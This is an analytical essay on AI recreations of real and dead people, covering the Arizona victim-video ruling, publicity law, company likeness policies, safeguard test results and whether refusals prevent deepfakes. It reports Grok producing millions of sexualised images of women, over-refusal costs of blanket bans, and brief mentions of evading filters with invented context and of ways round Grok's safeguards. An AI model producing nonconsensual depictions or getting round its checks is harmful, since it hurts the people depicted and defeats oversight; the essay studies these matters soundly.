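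On 30 September 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence. It held that the video was unreliable because it presented the sister's imagined version of Pelkey's thoughts as his own. The judges wrote, "No disclaimer could cure that error" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence*, 2026). They did not object to the authentic footage of Pelkey in the same video (Brown, *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair*, 2026).

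The state and the family argued that the video was clearly credited to Wales, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026). Few viewers get a clearer disclaimer than Lang did. He heard it at the start of the video, with the video's author in the room, and still attributed the forgiveness to Pelkey.

This is one judge's reaction, and the appeals court couldn't determine exactly how the video affected the sentence. Lang praised the video's forgiveness and then imposed the maximum, so it is unclear whether the video made the sentence harsher or more lenient. Wales says Lang spoke for about half an hour and mentioned the video only once, but Bot Mutiny points out that the court's excerpt of his remarks refers to it several times.

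Wales told Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, that she had wanted to sway the judge and is prepared to read the same words herself at the resentencing, which the law allows. If she reads them in her own voice, the court can see that they express her belief about her brother. The AI disclaimer explained how she had made the video, but the video also included the claim that it was "a true representation" of Pelkey. A notice that Wales had written the words would have been more useful, though it would have contradicted the impression that Pelkey's face and voice created.

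### Can a relative consent for the dead?

Wales tried hard to keep her own opinions out of the script. According to *‘Digital resurrection’ leaves legal, moral questions to the living* (O’Grady, 2026), a report on a Harvard panel, she wanted the maximum sentence but didn't have her brother ask for it. Wales also said she had stopped short of making him forgive Horcasitas, because she didn't know whether he would have, but Lang heard forgiveness anyway. Even a careful relative can't control which opinions viewers attribute to the dead.

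Kathleen Coleman, a classicist on the same panel, observed that "Nobody is ever completely predictable". Medical research gives some idea of how unpredictable people are, because doctors often ask relatives what a patient who can't make decisions would have chosen. In *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006) reviewed 16 studies and found that these surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly 68% of the time. The studies concerned medical treatment, but researchers could run the same test for AI recreations by asking living people what they would allow and asking their relatives to guess.

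Relatives may also approve something that the dead person would probably have disliked. Greta Garbo made her last film in 1941 and spent most of the next half-century avoiding interviews and photographers. In September 2026, the engineering company SKF released an advertisement in which an AI-made Garbo discusses industrial friction and says that she wants to be alone. Her family approved it, according to SmarterArticles' *Greta Garbo Asked to Be Let Alone* (2026). Her great-nephew, one of three relatives who manage her legacy, found the result touching and would not rule out a film role for the AI-made Garbo.

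Garbo's privacy in life doesn't prove that she would have refused. She may have wanted peace, which an advertisement can no longer disturb. But her family's approval is weak evidence that she would have agreed to sell bearings. People who manage a star's legacy may earn money by saying yes.

Her father's wishes give Zelda Williams's objection more support. In *Stop Making AI Videos of Robin Williams!*, Donaldson (2026) writes that Robin Williams was explicit in life about not wanting people to use him in this way. He also left a trust that restricted the exploitation of his image until 2039, 25 years after his death. When someone leaves instructions like these, they should count for more than a relative's later decision.

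If the dead person left no instructions, a relative's refusal should usually count for more than a relative's permission. Relatives who refuse are partly speaking for themselves, since they will come across the videos. If they agree, they can waive their own objections and license any property they own, but they can only guess at what the dead person would have accepted. That guess matters less for a private family scene than for an advertisement or a statement in court, where the recreation makes the dead person appear to support someone else's aim.

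### Do recreations help people who are grieving?

Wales said the Pelkey video helped her family heal, according to OPB, but the daughters of Williams and Carlin found strangers' videos of their fathers distressing. One likely reason for the difference is that Wales chose the words, pictures and audience, while Zelda Williams couldn't choose whether people sent her the clips.

Companies such as Seance AI and Re;memory already sell simulations of dead relatives, but there is little evidence about their effects. In *The "Conversation" about Loss* (2023), Xygkou and colleagues interviewed ten mourners who had used chatbots, some of them as simulations of the person who died. Several found this comforting. But all ten had chosen to use a chatbot, and the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether simulations ease grief or prolong it. A realistic video might also affect people differently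 from a chatbot's text.

Disclaimers have an unusual role here because the mourner already knows the person has died. A widow watching an AI version of her husband may find comfort in setting that knowledge aside for a few minutes. A prominent label could spoil the experience or stop her from relying too much on the simulation. Researchers could test both possibilities by varying the label and following mourners for several months, though they would need to offer support to anyone the recreation upset.

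### Seventy years in California

The law mostly treats a dead person's likeness as property. California's supreme court ruled in 1979 that the rights of Bela Lugosi, the actor who played Dracula, to his likeness ended when he died. The legislature responded by creating a right that survives death, and later extended it to 70 years, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining right of publicity*. The length of protection varies widely between states. The table shows when protection would end for three people if each state's period applied.

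| State and period | King (died 1968) | Garbo (died 1990) | Williams (died 2014) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, 20 years | 1988 | 2010 | 2034 |
| California, 70 years | 2038 | 2060 | 2084 |
| Oklahoma, 100 years | 2068 | 2090 | 2114 |
| Tennessee, potentially indefinite | No fixed end | No fixed end | No fixed end |

Protection depends on where the estate is based, as The Public's Radio's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after disrespectful depictions* notes, so an heir can't just pick the longest period of protection. King lived in Georgia, where the state supreme court ruled in 1982, in a case about plastic busts of him, that the right to control such uses of a person's likeness survives death.

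The right of publicity mainly covers commercial uses such as advertising, so an unpaid prank video may fall outside it. California narrowed that gap in 2024 with AB 1836, which extended its law on dead people to digital replicas and set minimum damages of $10,000. The law protects only people whose identity had commercial value when they died or gained it because of their death, which includes Robin Williams but excludes most local mayors.

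Defamation law wouldn't help the mayor's children either, because American law generally doesn't let anyone sue for a lie about a dead person. They might have no case over the bribery video, while a film star's heirs could sue over a harmless replica in an advertisement. These laws protect the commercial value of a celebrity's likeness far better than an ordinary person's reputation, so a company that follows only the law will leave most of the dead unprotected.

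### What an estate's veto would block

California's rules on replicas exempt news, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody. Like the NO FAKES bill, they also exempt documentary and biographical works, unless the maker deliberately presents the replica as authentic. A clear label therefore also helps these works stay exempt.

OpenAI's block on depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. was broader than California's law. Once Sora refused requests for his likeness, it stopped teachers from recreating a sermon that survives only as a transcript, as well as pranksters from showing him shoplifting. An estate's veto also blocks both uses unless the company adds exceptions like California's and its filters can apply them.

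In the 1990s, Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate sued CBS over a documentary that used long excerpts from his "I Have a Dream" speech. The makers of *Selma* (2014) wrote new speeches for King because another studio had the rights to the originals. Both examples involved copyright in King's words, but an estate that controlled his likeness could similarly license an admiring recreation and block a critical one.

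Under a veto over realistic AI depictions, historians could still use authentic footage, actors, drawings and text. The loss would be greatest for events that no camera recorded, such as the sermon the teacher wants to recreate, where a recreation could help students imagine the occasion. But viewers could easily mistake it for archive film, so the teacher would need a more informative notice than "AI-generated". The teacher could explain there that the words come from a transcript and that AI supplied the voice, the gestures and the crowd. Using the transcript also avoids the error the Arizona judges identified, because nobody has to guess what King would have said.

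## What do the companies' systems allow and refuse now?

The teacher couldn't use Sora to recreate the sermon, because OpenAI closed the app in April 2026. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the closing date for the version that other developers could build into their products. OpenAI also decided against offering video generation in ChatGPT, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026). ChatGPT still makes images, and OpenAI's voice models still produce speech.

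When OpenAI announced the closure, The Keyword named Google's Veo 3.1 and ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 as the remaining alternatives for video. Veo might refuse the teacher's request, since Google designed Veo 3 to avoid depicting historical figures. Seedance, then in limited testing, accepts pictures, sound and video as well as text. A system that accepts photographs can depict people its developers have never heard of, and blocking a list of famous people would not protect them.

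### OpenAI's rule on likenesses

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid using someone's likeness, including a photorealistic image or voice, without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". The current version took effect on 20 November, but the clause is probably older, because OpenAI's summary of the changes in this version doesn't mention likenesses.

A user breaks OpenAI's rule only if the person depicted hasn't consented and the result could also confuse people. A realistic picture made without permission might therefore be allowed if a label leaves nobody in doubt that it is fake. A rule based on consent alone would forbid the picture even with a label.

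OpenAI doesn't explain whether someone who posts a labeled picture is responsible only for that post or also for what others could easily do with it. Suppose a resident posts a realistic picture of the mayor taking a bribe, with "AI-generated: this never happened" printed across the middle. Few people who see that post will be confused, but someone could edit the words out and post the picture again. Holding the resident responsible for that risk would protect the mayor more but be less fair to the resident.

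Ordinary viewers can't see OpenAI's own marks, so a user who wants to rely on a label has to add a visible one. Many Sora videos, however, carried a moving watermark that included the creator's name, as OpenAI explained shortly before closing the app. Viewers could learn from it that the video was AI-made and who was responsible for it.

Several other clauses in the policies don't mention authenticity. OpenAI forbids non-consensual intimate content and harassment, so a sexual deepfake would break its rules even with a label. It also forbids defamation, but a label could matter indirectly there, because a picture that everyone understands to be fake may not amount to a false claim about anyone.

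OpenAI also prohibits political campaigning, even with the consent of the person depicted. A mayor running for re-election may not use ChatGPT to make a flattering campaign picture of themselves, however clearly they label it. The Republican committee's Schumer video would break the same rule, however large its disclaimer. The parody of Kamala Harris is a harder case because Christopher Kohls was acting on his own when he mocked a candidate, and OpenAI would have to decide whether that counts as campaigning.

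The table sets out OpenAI's rules for images. The rule on editing photographs comes from guidance dated July 2025.

| Subject | OpenAI's rule | Can a disclaimer change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Living people, private or public | No use of a likeness without consent if it could confuse authenticity | Possibly, if it removes the confusion |
| The dead | Not stated | Not stated |
| Satire | No exception stated | Possibly, for the same reason |
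| Sexual images | No intimate content without consent | No |
| Editing someone's photograph | Explicit consent required | No |
| Election campaigns | Not allowed | No |
| Marks on the file | C2PA metadata and SynthID | – |
| Complaints | People can report misuse, and users can appeal against penalties | – |

OpenAI can also grant particular partners exceptions to its policies, after considering who they are, what they plan to do and what safeguards they have. A museum might be able to negotiate an exception for an exhibition, but an individual satirist probably couldn't, and approval would take too long for jokes about the news.

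### Photographs and public figures

OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) barred users from editing a picture of any real person without that person's explicit consent. Taken literally, this requires a stranger's permission to remove them from the background of a beach photograph, which few people would think necessary. The rule makes more sense for edits that change what the person seems to be doing.

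OpenAI acknowledged in its guidance that its image generator could often depict public figures from a written request. Those who objected could opt out through a form, whereas private people had to agree before anyone edited their photographs. In Sora, OpenAI tried to block living public figures unless they had recorded themselves for the app. The company said it set tighter rules for Sora than for images because Sora's output was more realistic and included motion and sound.

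These differences have a reasonable basis, since an upload is a natural point to require a private person's consent. But the form's test was fame rather than public office, so an actor was in the same position as a president. It also left it to the person depicted to object, as Meta's opt-out did.

The guidance also treated hiding the use of AI as a form of misleading people, so someone who removed the label from the mayor's picture before posting it could break OpenAI's rules. This rule could help OpenAI punish a user, but it doesn't apply to a stranger who finds the picture on social media and crops out the label.

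### The filter decides before anyone adds a caption

OpenAI's Usage policies govern what people do with its products, while its filters allow or block a picture before anyone has posted it. A satirist who requests a realistic picture of a mayor taking cash may get a refusal despite planning to label it unmistakably, because the filter has only the request to go on. Another user could request a picture of the mayor opening a library, pass every check, and then post it as news of an opening that never took place.

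OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, acknowledges this limit. It says that some violations, such as scams, are hard to address through the model's behaviour because they depend on what happens to the content afterwards. OpenAI therefore deals with them mainly through other parts of its system.

The filters consider some evidence of purpose. OpenAI said the monitor in its April image generator was trained to reason about content policies, and in September it said the monitor in Images 2.5 was also trained to reason about "prompt intent". Checking an uploaded picture together with the written request also matters, because each can be harmless by itself. For example, combining a colleague's portrait with a request for a police mugshot creates false evidence of an arrest.

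Writing "this is a parody" or "she said I could" might influence whether OpenAI's system allows a request, but OpenAI hasn't published how much weight it gives such claims. Plainly comic content in the request is better evidence of satire than the word "parody."

OpenAI also seems wary of some satire even when its purpose is clear. Its test set for Images 2.5 includes "religious satire" among the things its safeguards should protect against. The Supreme Court protected the Falwell parody, a crude joke about a preacher, but a picture version of it could count as religious satire. A company has its own reasons to refuse lawful jokes, and OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as one of three main aims.

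### What the October 2026 Model Spec adds

OpenAI published a new version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company wants its models to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. The company reorganised the document around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

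These values give reasons both for and against fulfilling a request to depict the mayor. Faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI calls the foundation of its approach, favours helping the user make the picture. Harm minimisation requires the model to respect firm safety boundaries and consider the foreseeable consequences of its actions, such as somebody reposting a realistic bribery picture without its label. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, who should include the mayor even though the mayor isn't part of the conversation.

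The values don't produce an answer by themselves, so a good deal depends on which instructions have priority. The 2025 version arranged them in five levels:

- root rules, which nobody can override in a conversation
- system rules, which OpenAI can vary between products or groups of users
- instructions from developers who build on OpenAI's models
- instructions from users
- guidelines, which the model can set aside when the context suggests that it should.

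Mowshowitz (2026) compares the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and says this hierarchy is fundamentally unchanged. A user's disclaimer therefore can't override a root rule. If a root rule forbids a sexual picture of a real person, adding "parody" to the request doesn't change that. But if no higher rule forbids the picture, the disclaimer can help the model infer what the user wants and how they plan to use the picture.

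Mowshowitz also reports that OpenAI's explanation of its top-level "root" rules now puts more emphasis on not exposing private information and not breaking applicable laws. New laws on likenesses could therefore affect what the model agrees to do. The DEFIANCE Act would give the model a clearer reason to refuse than the NO FAKES bill, which restricts only publication.

The new section on context may be more useful for satire than any label. OpenAI wants the model to infer what people intend from the conversation, its memories of the user and other evidence. An hour spent writing a sketch about the town's potholes is good evidence that a picture of the mayor beside one is a joke, whereas an hour of complaints about a former partner, followed by an upload of the partner's photograph, suggests the user may want to hurt them. Someone could still invent a convincing history to deceive the model,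 though that takes more effort than typing "parody".

The model may be unable to resolve its doubts by asking. Under the 2025 version's rules on illicit behaviour, the assistant should never decide whether to refuse by asking users about their intent. If the intent was unclear and no other rule applied, it should usually assume the best and help. This spares honest users from questions that dishonest users would answer with lies anyway. But it also means that the model usually helps someone who says nothing about their plans, while it refuses someone who admits wanting to smear the mayor.

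The new version also bars the model from getting around a restriction through delegation or indirect action. This matters because ChatGPT's chat model sends picture requests to a separate generator. If the chat model isn't allowed to make a picture, it shouldn't reword the request so that the generator will accept it, or pass the task to another AI system.

Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't show the model or a reader what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. A worked example would help for a realistic picture of an official that is labelled as satire but believable without the label, because two reasonable readers of the five values could disagree about whether ChatGPT should make it.

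### Meta, xAI and Google

Other companies have set different limits. Each row in the table shows one system on one date, because several of these rules lasted only a few months or applied to only one product.

| System | Date | Rule for real people | Closest candidate rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's image generator | November 2026 | No likeness without consent if it could confuse authenticity; no intimate, harassing or defamatory content | Content rule, with consent as a way to comply |
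| OpenAI's Sora | March 2026, closed in April | Permission from the person shown, or the uploader's word for photographs | Consent rule, with content limits |
| Meta's Instagram tagging in Muse Image | July 2026, withdrawn after three days | Adults with public accounts available unless they opted out | Content rule, with an opt-out |
| xAI's Grok on X | January 2026 | No editing of real people's photographs to show them in revealing clothing | Content rule |
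| Google's Veo 3 | October 2025 | Designed to avoid celebrities and historical figures | Blanket refusal, but only for famous people |

None of these companies treated a label as sufficient on its own. OpenAI comes closest for ordinary pictures, since avoiding confusion is one way to comply with its likeness clause. Sora required permission as well as a watermark.

Users of Meta's tagging feature didn't need permission, so claiming consent would have made no difference. *Meta's Muse Image Faces Backlash Over Instagram Consent* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Meta excluded private accounts but didn't explain how it would treat a child who appeared in an adult's public post.

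The opt-out also did little for people who discovered the feature late. Ticong reports that opting out blocked future pictures but left existing ones available. People could report pictures that broke Meta's rules, but a harmless-looking picture they didn't want might not break any. Sora's users, by contrast, could delete unwanted videos of their characters without showing that the videos violated a policy.

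X's rule for Grok, which concerns revealing clothing, is narrower. It deals with the abuse that had caused the public outcry, but an image of a fully dressed mayor taking an envelope of cash would have to be covered by a separate rule on deception or defamation. Narrow rules are easier to apply than a general ban on harmful depictions, because software can detect revealing clothing more reliably than an unfair accusation. But companies tend to write them after people have found a way to do harm.

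With Veo 3, Google avoided many of these judgements by focusing on whether the person was famous. This approach blocks both smears and harmless jokes about celebrities, but it gives less protection to a colleague or former partner unless Google also checks uploaded photographs.

### How well do the safeguards follow the rules?

OpenAI has published tests of its safeguards for Images 2.5. It wrote difficult requests designed to produce forbidden pictures, ran them through the whole system and had software judge the results. It tested two versions of the generator. The table shows the results for one of them, Sunburst, in the categories closest to depictions of real people.

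| Kind of request | Acceptable picture | Blocked | Forbidden picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Other, including compromising depictions of real people | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% |
| All categories | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |

The system rarely showed a forbidden picture, but it also blocked few requests. Nine out of ten political requests written to produce a forbidden picture ended with one that the software classified as acceptable. OpenAI's explanation for an earlier generator was that the version of Images 2.0 that reasons before drawing had learned in training to turn harmful requests into safe ones. Someone who asks for a picture of the mayor taking a bribe might then receive one of an unrecognisable official.

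This is a third option between making a depiction and refusing it. It works well for a user who only needs an illustration of corruption, but wastes the time of a satirist whose joke is about this particular mayor. The figures also depend on what the judging software classifies as acceptable. If that includes pictures of recognisable politicians, the 90.4% includes some depictions that the politicians would object to.

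There were too few failures for comparisons between versions to reveal much. Judging from the percentages, the sexual category contained about 193 requests, so Sunburst showed one forbidden picture and its predecessor, Images 2.0, showed four. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between versions in the share of forbidden pictures shown, in this category or any other.

OpenAI also grouped compromising depictions of real people with religious figures, attempts to trick the system and several other problems, so the 1.64% rate could be too high or too low for real people. Even a low rate can matter if people try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1.64% chance of producing a forbidden picture, someone would have about a 50% chance of getting at least one after 42 attempts, because (1 − 0.0164)^42 is roughly 0.5. But repeated versions of one request tend to succeed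 or fail together, and OpenAI can suspend the account, so the true number could be very different.

The test of the April generator shows why a company needs to check the finished picture as well as the request. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the company reports that the standard version made 3,112 pictures from difficult requests, of which software judged 685 to violate its rules. The safeguards caught 658 of these, as follows:

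| What detected the forbidden picture | Number |
|---|---|
| Checks on both the request and the picture | 469 |
| Check on the picture only | 129 |
| Check on the request only | 60 |
| Neither | 27 |

The check on the request did not flag 156 of the 685 cases (23%), so a system that relied only on the user's words would have shown all of these pictures. The check on the finished picture caught most of them. It also has an advantage when users lie about their purpose, because a false claim of parody doesn't change what the picture shows.

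The version that reasons before drawing produced forbidden pictures much less often than the standard version, in 464 of 6,944 attempts, but the safeguards caught a smaller share of them, 87.5% compared with 96.1%. As a result, forbidden pictures got past the safeguards at nearly the same rate, in about 0.8% of attempts with the reasoning version and about 0.9% with the standard one. A plausible explanation for the lower catch rate is that the forbidden pictures the reasoning version still produces are borderline ones, which are also the hardest for a filter to recognise.

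These tests used only requests the system was supposed to refuse, so they can't show how often it refuses a legitimate satirist or a family with an old photograph. A filter that blocked everything would have scored perfectly. OpenAI's 2025 test was more informative because it also measured needless refusals.

In an outside comparison, Hoag and colleagues found much larger differences between companies than OpenAI found between its own versions. But a company may guard the characters and logos in that test more carefully than faces, so we can't infer from the refusal rates how often each system would depict the mayor.

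They also don't show whether a disclaimer changes the result. Researchers could test this by sending each system the same request in four forms: with no explanation, with a promise to label the result, with a claim that it is parody, and with a claim that the person depicted has agreed. They would need about 200 requests in each group to distinguish reliably between a system that complies 10% of the time and one that complies 20% of the time. They should also include people who have agreed to take part, to test uploads of private photographs without making unwanted pictures of anyone.

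## What does refusal prevent, and what does it cost?

If ChatGPT refuses to make a picture of a mayor taking a bribe, the user can try another tool. Critics conclude that refusal mostly inconveniences people with good reasons for asking. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and reject it, arguing that fewer people make harmful depictions when doing so takes more effort, skill or money. Most of the measurements relevant to this dispute concern sexual deepfakes, so they are weaker evidence about fake confessions and political smears.

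### Tools that don't refuse

*Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, identifies 181 websites where users can upload a photograph of a real person and turn it into a sexual image. The sites averaged 40.1 million visitors a month in total between December 2025 and March 2026, though anyone who used several sites may be counted more than once. Most sites offer a few free images and then charge, in some cases $1 or less per image. People in the UK could open 163 of them, and only two of those checked that users were adults.

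People with more technical skill can adapt an open-weight model to generate one person's face by adding a LoRA, a small file trained on a handful of photographs of that person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found more than 34,000 downloadable models adapted to depict identifiable people, most of them on the sharing site Civitai.

These model files are hard to get rid of. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) collected 23,947 listings for image models whose makers advertised uses that hosting sites forbid or restrict, mostly sexual ones. The original host had already banned 12% of them, but an archive called CivArchive still led users to working copies. When the hosting site Civitai tightened its rules on 23 April 2025, *Monet* reports a mass migration of models to CivArchive the next day. But only 935 of the listings offered a real person's likeness, so the 12% figure mainly describes other kinds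 of model.

### Why did Grok make so many?

Nudify sites were already popular when X users began asking Grok, in public replies, to undress women. Grok still seems to have added substantially to the total number of such images, which suggests that the existing sites were not equally good substitutes for it. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December 2025, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. They conservatively estimate that 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women.

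*Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reports a comparison in which Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, while five leading sites for such images averaged 79. The real gap was probably much smaller, because the sites in ISD's study together received more than 50,000 visitors an hour and must have made many images that outsiders couldn't count.

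Grok was easy to use, and it posted the result where the woman and her followers would see it. Elon Musk also publicised the feature by sharing an AI-made picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. We can't tell how much each of these contributed, or how many users would otherwise have gone to a nudify site. But a fourteenfold increase in nine days is hard to explain unless many of them wouldn't have bothered.

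### What changed when X tightened the rules

AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* found that about half of the images Grok posted in late December showed people in minimal clothing. The group's *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share was below 10% by 13–14 January. X announced its ban on edits that show people in revealing clothing only on 14 January, so most of the fall may be due to its earlier decision to limit image generation to paying subscribers, or to safeguards it hadn't yet announced.

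ISD counted more than 33,000 posts in February and more than 15,000 in March that still asked Grok to change a woman's appearance, even though Grok seemed to have stopped complying. These continued requests are good evidence that refusal prevented some public images. They don't show that refusal caused the whole decline from the January peak, because some users would have lost interest anyway.

Others may have continued in private. Grok's website and app stayed open, and AI Forensics reports that they would make far more explicit images than Grok's account on X. *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) describes a mid-January analysis in which most of the content users made with Grok showed nudity or sexual activity. None of these sources tracked individual users, so they can't show how many moved from X to the app.

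When people make these images in a private app instead of in public replies, the woman in the photograph still benefits somewhat, because her colleagues no longer find them under her post. But she also can't see who made them or report them.

### When a host bans or closes

In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people, citing pressure from payment processors and new laws (404 Media, *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*). In response, users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, another hosting site (404 Media, *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*). That is about 15% of the 34,000 that researchers had counted earlier. The rest may have become harder to find, but some probably survive in archives or on people's computers.

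Not everyone can use the files, even when they're available. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examines a community on the message board 4chan where people ask strangers to make sexual images, usually of someone who isn't a celebrity. Nearly all the sexual models members shared came through one archive of models that other sites had removed, yet only 22.6% of the requests received a response. People who depend on someone else's skill often don't get the image there, though they could pay a nudify site instead.

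Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, tried to measure substitution directly. MrDeepfakes, a large forum for sexual deepfakes, closed on 5 May 2025, a week after the House passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. They treated the two events as one and looked at activity on three other forums. They estimated what would have happened on each forum without the events by using a weighted average of activity in its other pornographic sections. Before the events, this average had closely matched activity in the forum's deepfake section. Afterward, one forum's deepfake section received 737 more posts a week than estimated, 4chan's request board about 3,300 more, and the third forum's section for AI-made images about 100 more.

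The paper concludes that activity moved to other sites instead of shrinking. The closure and the law didn't stop people from posting, but it's doubtful that they caused the increase. Better image generators would increase posts in a deepfake section without affecting ordinary pornography. With the paper's method, that growth would wrongly look like an effect of the closure. On the forum with 737 extra posts, the rise also began in March, before either event. MrDeepfakes had received only about 130 posts a week on average over its seven years, so its former users probably don't account for all the extra activity.

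Stability AI filtered adult images out of the training data for version 2 of its open-weight image generator, Stable Diffusion. Kamachee and colleagues found 186 adult models on Civitai based on version 2, compared with 37,075 based on version 1 and 19,015 based on a later version, SDXL, whose training data seems to have included adult images again. Filtering appears to have made version 2 much less useful for pornography. But people could still use version 1, so the figures don't show that they made fewer adult images.

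Kamachee and colleagues also compare deepfakes with film piracy. They cite research in which removing links to pirated copies from search results increased legal sales by 11–14%, even though determined people could still find the copies. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because people can buy a film legally instead of pirating it, but have no legal alternative if they want a sexual image of a classmate. The argument is strongest for teenagers acting on impulse, who may stop after one refusal.

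A company could test whether refusals send users to nudify sites by introducing a stricter rule in some countries a few weeks before others. Researchers could then check whether visits to those sites rose more in the countries that got the rule first. No such comparison exists for political depictions either. A satirist refused by ChatGPT might switch to an open-weight model that adds no watermark, and viewers would then be less likely to learn that the video was fake.

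### How would a system recognise a private person?

A blanket refusal seems easier to apply than a content rule because the system doesn't have to interpret the scene, though it still has to determine whether the person depicted exists.

Blocking a list of names works reasonably well for celebrities, though it would also block a plumber who shares a film star's name and wants a poster for his business. It works badly for everyone else, because almost every believable name belongs to somebody. If a novelist asks for a portrait of a fictional character called Daniel Reed, refusing would protect nobody's likeness, since the generator has no information about what any real Daniel Reed looks like. The name could still do harm if the novelist has a neighbour called Daniel Reed and the portrait shows a man in handcuffs captioned with that name.

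To recognise private people by their faces, a company would need a database of those faces, which raises the same privacy problem as an opt-out for private individuals. A larger database would also produce more false matches. Suppose, for illustration, that the software wrongly matches two different faces once in every 100,000 comparisons. With 10,000 people in the database, a fictional face has about a 10% chance of matching at least one of them (1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 0.095). With a million people, a false match is almost certain. The company could require a closer match, but the system would then miss more of the people it is supposed to protect.

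Uploads are simpler in one way, because the system can refuse to edit any photograph that contains a face, without knowing whose it is. But that would stop people from editing pictures of themselves, and the photograph alone doesn't show whether the person in it is the user, a friend who agreed or a stranger who didn't.

A content rule avoids much of this difficulty for sexual images, because a request to undress someone is recognisable whoever the person is. *Grok'd*, by the research organisation Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), analyses 1,625 abusive requests that X users sent to Grok during one hour in January. More than half used similar or repeated wording that served no purpose except to undress or degrade someone. CIR argues that X could have blocked these phrases with little effect on other users. But the sample included only abusive requests, so it doesn't establish how many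 legitimate requests such a filter would block. The filter would also need constant updating, because CIR's analysts found two ways around Grok's safeguards in only 15 minutes.

### What would people lose?

The cost of a blanket refusal depends on whether a cartoon, painting or synthetic voice that resembles nobody would do the same job.

| Use | Would a stylised or generic version do? |
|---|---|
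| Illustrating a news story | Usually |
| Teaching history | Often, though it loses some of the effect |
| Changing an actor's age in a film, with consent | No, unless the film is animated |
| Restoring the voice of someone who can no longer speak | Only for conveying the words |
| Editing one's own photograph | No |

News organisations would lose the least from refusal. A drawing of two ministers arguing in a closed meeting conveys the point and can't pass for a photograph, much as courtroom sketches show trials that cameras can't film. Realism would mostly add a risk that readers will think a photographer was there.

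A history teacher who wants to recreate an unrecorded sermon by Martin Luther King Jr. has a better case for realism, but an actor could still read the sermon over a painted scene. Students would learn what King said, though they wouldn't hear it in a voice like his.

When a film needs an actor to look 30 years younger, the younger face has to match the surrounding footage, so stylising it doesn't help. The actor may have agreed to every scene. If so, a blanket refusal would override that agreement and protect nobody, because the person with the strongest claim to object wants the work to go ahead.

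Refusal does the most harm when it stops people from restoring a lost voice. People with motor neurone disease can lose their speech, and a system trained on old recordings can let them speak in something close to their own voice. A generic synthetic voice would let them communicate, but their children wouldn't hear the voice they remember. Fraudsters can use the same technology to impersonate a relative, so companies offering it have a reason to check who is asking. But refusing to recreate a user's own voice does that user considerable harm and benefits no one else.

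Editing one's own photographs is probably a far more common use. Someone might want to remove a shirt stain from a photo for a job application or repair a torn wedding picture, and a cartoon wouldn't serve either purpose. A company could exempt these edits because they don't invent an event, but its rule would then depend on what an edit changes and would no longer be a blanket refusal.

Some adults also want sexual images of themselves. Kamachee and colleagues point out that a model needs much the same abilities to make consensual images as abusive ones. A developer who filters adult content from an open-weight model therefore prevents both, while a company that runs the system itself can at least try to check consent.

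### An example with 10,000 requests

Whether refusal does more good than harm depends on how many requests are harmful, how accurately the filters identify them, and how many people switch to another system when refused. All the numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose a company receives 10,000 requests for realistic depictions of identifiable people, of which 1,000 are harmful and 9,000 are legitimate. Under a blanket refusal, the system recognises and refuses 95% of each kind, or 950 harmful requests and 8,550 legitimate ones. Under a content rule, it refuses 80% of the harmful requests (800) and wrongly refuses 5% of the legitimate ones (450). The blanket refusal stops 150 more harmful requests than the content rule, but also 8,100 more legitimate ones.

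Refusing a harmful request prevents a depiction only if the user doesn't make it with another tool. If a share *s* of these users switch tools and make it anyway, the blanket refusal prevents 950 × (1 − *s*) harmful depictions and the content rule prevents 800 × (1 − *s*). The table shows the results for three invented values of *s*.

| Refused users who make the harmful depiction elsewhere | Prevented by blanket refusal | Prevented by content rule | Extra legitimate requests refused for each extra harmful depiction prevented |
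|---|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 800 | 54 |
| Half | 475 | 400 | 108 |
| Nine in ten | 95 | 80 | 540 |

Even when nine in ten users go elsewhere, the content rule still prevents 80 harmful depictions. Substitution is a much bigger problem for the blanket refusal, which then prevents only 15 more harmful depictions than the content rule while still refusing 8,100 more legitimate requests.

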